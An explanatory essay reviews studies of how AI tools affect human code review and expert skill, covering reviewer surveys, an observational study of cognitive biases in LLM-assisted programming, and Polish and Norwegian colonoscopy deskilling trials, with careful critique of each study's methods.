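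The answers depended heavily on who was asked. Interviewees, who mostly had heavy review loads, said that the same mistakes now recur more often and that code authors more often fail to deal with review comments. Survey respondents said that both problems had become less common. All the respondents worked for one company that promotes AI, and its researchers ran the survey, although it was anonymous. Only 8% of respondents had started reviewing after AI-written code arrived, so the survey provides little evidence about such reviewers.

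### AI use and the review backlog

Reviewers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.16). None of the study's four measures of AI use or exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up.

Overloaded reviewers have the most reason to adopt AI tools, so the result doesn't show that the tools made things worse. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Suppose busy reviewers would rate the difficulty of reviewing at 8 out of 10 without AI and 7 with it, while reviewers with few changes to read rate it at 4 and don't use AI. The tool then helps everyone who uses it, but its users still report more difficulty than non-users. A fairer comparison would match reviewers who receive similar numbers of changes. However, the result counts against the idea that adopting AI review is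 enough to clear the backlog.

### Watching developers work with an LLM

Observers can see behaviour that developers wouldn't think to mention. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals each work for an hour on their own projects. The developers thought aloud while they worked and answered questions afterwards. They were writing code, not reviewing colleagues' changes, but they constantly had to decide what to do with an LLM's suggestions.

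The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line, running the program or writing a prompt. They labelled each action with any biases they recognised, using 15 categories they had drawn up with a cognitive psychologist. They found no examples of two of the categories.

| | Labelled as biased | Not labelled as biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions involving an LLM | 456 (56.4%) | 352 | 808 |
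| Other actions | 527 (43.7%) | 678 | 1,205 |
| All actions | 983 (48.8%) | 1,030 | 2,013 |

The paper's abstract wrongly states that interactions with LLMs account for 56.4% of the biased actions. The table shows that the researchers labelled 56.4% of LLM actions as biased. LLM actions made up 46.4% of all biased actions (456 of 983).

The difference between 56.4% and 43.7% is statistically significant in the paper's test, but the test treats all 2,013 actions as independent. The actions came from 14 people, and one bad decision could lead to a run of biased actions. Developers also chose when to use the LLM and may have used it for the tasks where they were most likely to go wrong anyway.

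### Reversed actions

Zhou and colleagues estimated the harm from biases by counting reversed actions, which are actions that developers later had to undo, redo or discard. For example, one developer pasted in styling code from ChatGPT that broke the page, then needed ChatGPT's help to restore it. The table gives the results for the two most frequent categories among LLM actions and for the category with the highest reversal rate.

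| Category | LLM actions | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification (taking a quick result despite later costs) | 156 | 29.5% |
| Suggester preference (includes automation bias) | 102 | 21.6% |
| Fixation (includes anchoring) | 76 | 43.4% |
| All LLM actions | 808 | 29.5% |

Automation bias probably looks safer than average here because reversals, like the reverts described earlier, include only the mistakes people notice, and someone who accepts a suggestion without checking it is less likely to notice a mistake. An hour is also a short time for a subtle bug to surface. The researchers call the measure a lower bound.

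Some reversals do no harm. Trying a suggestion and discarding it when it doesn't work can be a quick way to learn something.

The bias labels hardly predicted reversals. Developers reversed 29.8% of the LLM actions that the researchers labelled as biased and 29.0% of the others, a figure calculated from the published totals. Either the labels did not identify the harmful decisions, or reversals are a poor measure of harm.

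### Bias labels without a right answer

The main objection to the study is that the researchers labelled decisions as biased without knowing what the right decision was. One developer building a dashboard didn't want to deal with HTML, so he asked ChatGPT for a complete solution in Python and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another AI tool, and after seven minutes he had a version that ran without errors.

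Zhou and colleagues give this as an example of suggester preference. It may have been, but running the code was also an easy way to test it, and reading every version might have taken longer than seven minutes. We can't call the decision biased without knowing what careful reading would have found and how much harm the remaining faults would do.

Underreliance is clearer in another case, because the right answer is known. ChatGPT gave a developer a faulty answer to a debugging question, and he then dismissed a later, correct answer because it seemed to repeat the earlier one.

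The labels also cover some harmless behaviour, such as saying "thank you" to a chatbot, which was counted as treating it like a person. The researchers settled the labels by discussion and did not publish how often they would have agreed independently. The 56.4% is therefore best read as the share of LLM actions in which observers saw something resembling a bias, not as an error rate.

Zhou and colleagues also asked 22 other developers how often programmers behave in various biased ways. More than half said that programmers often or always stick with default options, and more than half said the same about seeing patterns that aren't there. The observers had seen neither in 2,013 actions. Suggester preference, the second most common bias in the LLM actions, was not among the eight biases that most respondents said occur often or always. Automation bias may be easier to notice in other people's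 work than in one's own, though with groups this small the mismatch could have other causes. A default that someone silently accepts is also hard to spot in a recording.

### How shallow review might erode skill

Reviewers who rely on a tool for long enough may become worse at reviewing without it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea from programmers' writing on blogs and Reddit. An LLM labelled the claims in a random sample of 3,100 documents, and the researchers used the labels to build a theory of how AI affects code review.

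Part of the theory is that shallow review reinforces itself. When people have more code to review, they review it less deeply, so they get less practice and understand the code less well. Both make them worse at reviewing, and their next review is shallower still. Programmers who write less code themselves may also lose the coding skill that reviewing depends on.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this theory as proposed but not validated, and acknowledge that such writing over-represents vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell. Some of it may be LLM-written. The opposite effect is also plausible, because carefully reviewing AI-written code could train people to spot subtle bugs.

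Even if every link in the loop is real, the decline may level off. Suppose work pressure makes reviews 10% shallower, which reduces skill by 5%, and that loss of skill makes reviews another 2% shallower. Each further round adds only a fifth as much as the one before, so reviews end up 12.5% shallower in total. Skill would collapse only if each round did at least as much damage as the previous one, and nobody has measured how strong the links are.

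Newman and colleagues' survey partly supports the first steps. Respondents reported shallower reviews, and 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. They were divided on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed). On GitHub, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. This contrasts with the measured fall in human review at the company described earlier, but the GitHub data don't show how deep the new reviews were.

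### Endoscopists without their AI tool

In a survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Researchers have to measure how well experts work without the tool to find out whether they are losing skills.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The tool marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the centres switched it on or off at random according to the date. The earlier colonoscopies came from the three months before the tool arrived, and the later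 ones from the "off" days in the three months afterwards. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. In a review, Sánchez searched for direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians and found only this study.

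But the patients may have changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the later period, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37% of the unaided cases, so the researchers could only partly check whether the two groups were alike. The two three-month periods may also differ because of the season.

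Detection fell at all four centres, and it fell most at those with the highest starting rates. That pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, but regression should also have raised detection at the centres that started with low rates.

The results with AI are a stronger reason for doubt. If endoscopists had only become worse at working without the tool, detection with it should have stayed at 28.4% or risen, but it was 25.3%. One possible explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If endoscopists searched as carefully as before with AI on and the tool made no difference, this would explain about half of the six-point fall in detection without the tool. If the tool helped, it would explain more than half. Alternatively, endoscopists may have searched less carefully even with AI on, or the lower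 rate with AI could be chance. Centres that never adopted the tool would have made a useful comparison group, since the suspension of screening presumably affected them too.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear skill loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists performed before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

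| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced group, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 5 points to a rise of 2, so a decline can't be ruled out. The experienced endoscopists had no detectable benefit from the tool, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced group gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

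A three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary practice could again have masked an effect.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because endoscopists in Poland were still using the tool on other days, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any skill loss may disappear once endoscopists stop using the tool. The Polish endoscopists might have kept their ability but got out of the habit of searching hard.

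Code reviewers could have either problem. A team could find out which by switching the tool off and testing them on planted defects, first right away and again a few weeks later. If they recover quickly, they had probably stopped looking carefully but could still find the defects. If they don't, they may need to relearn how to find them.
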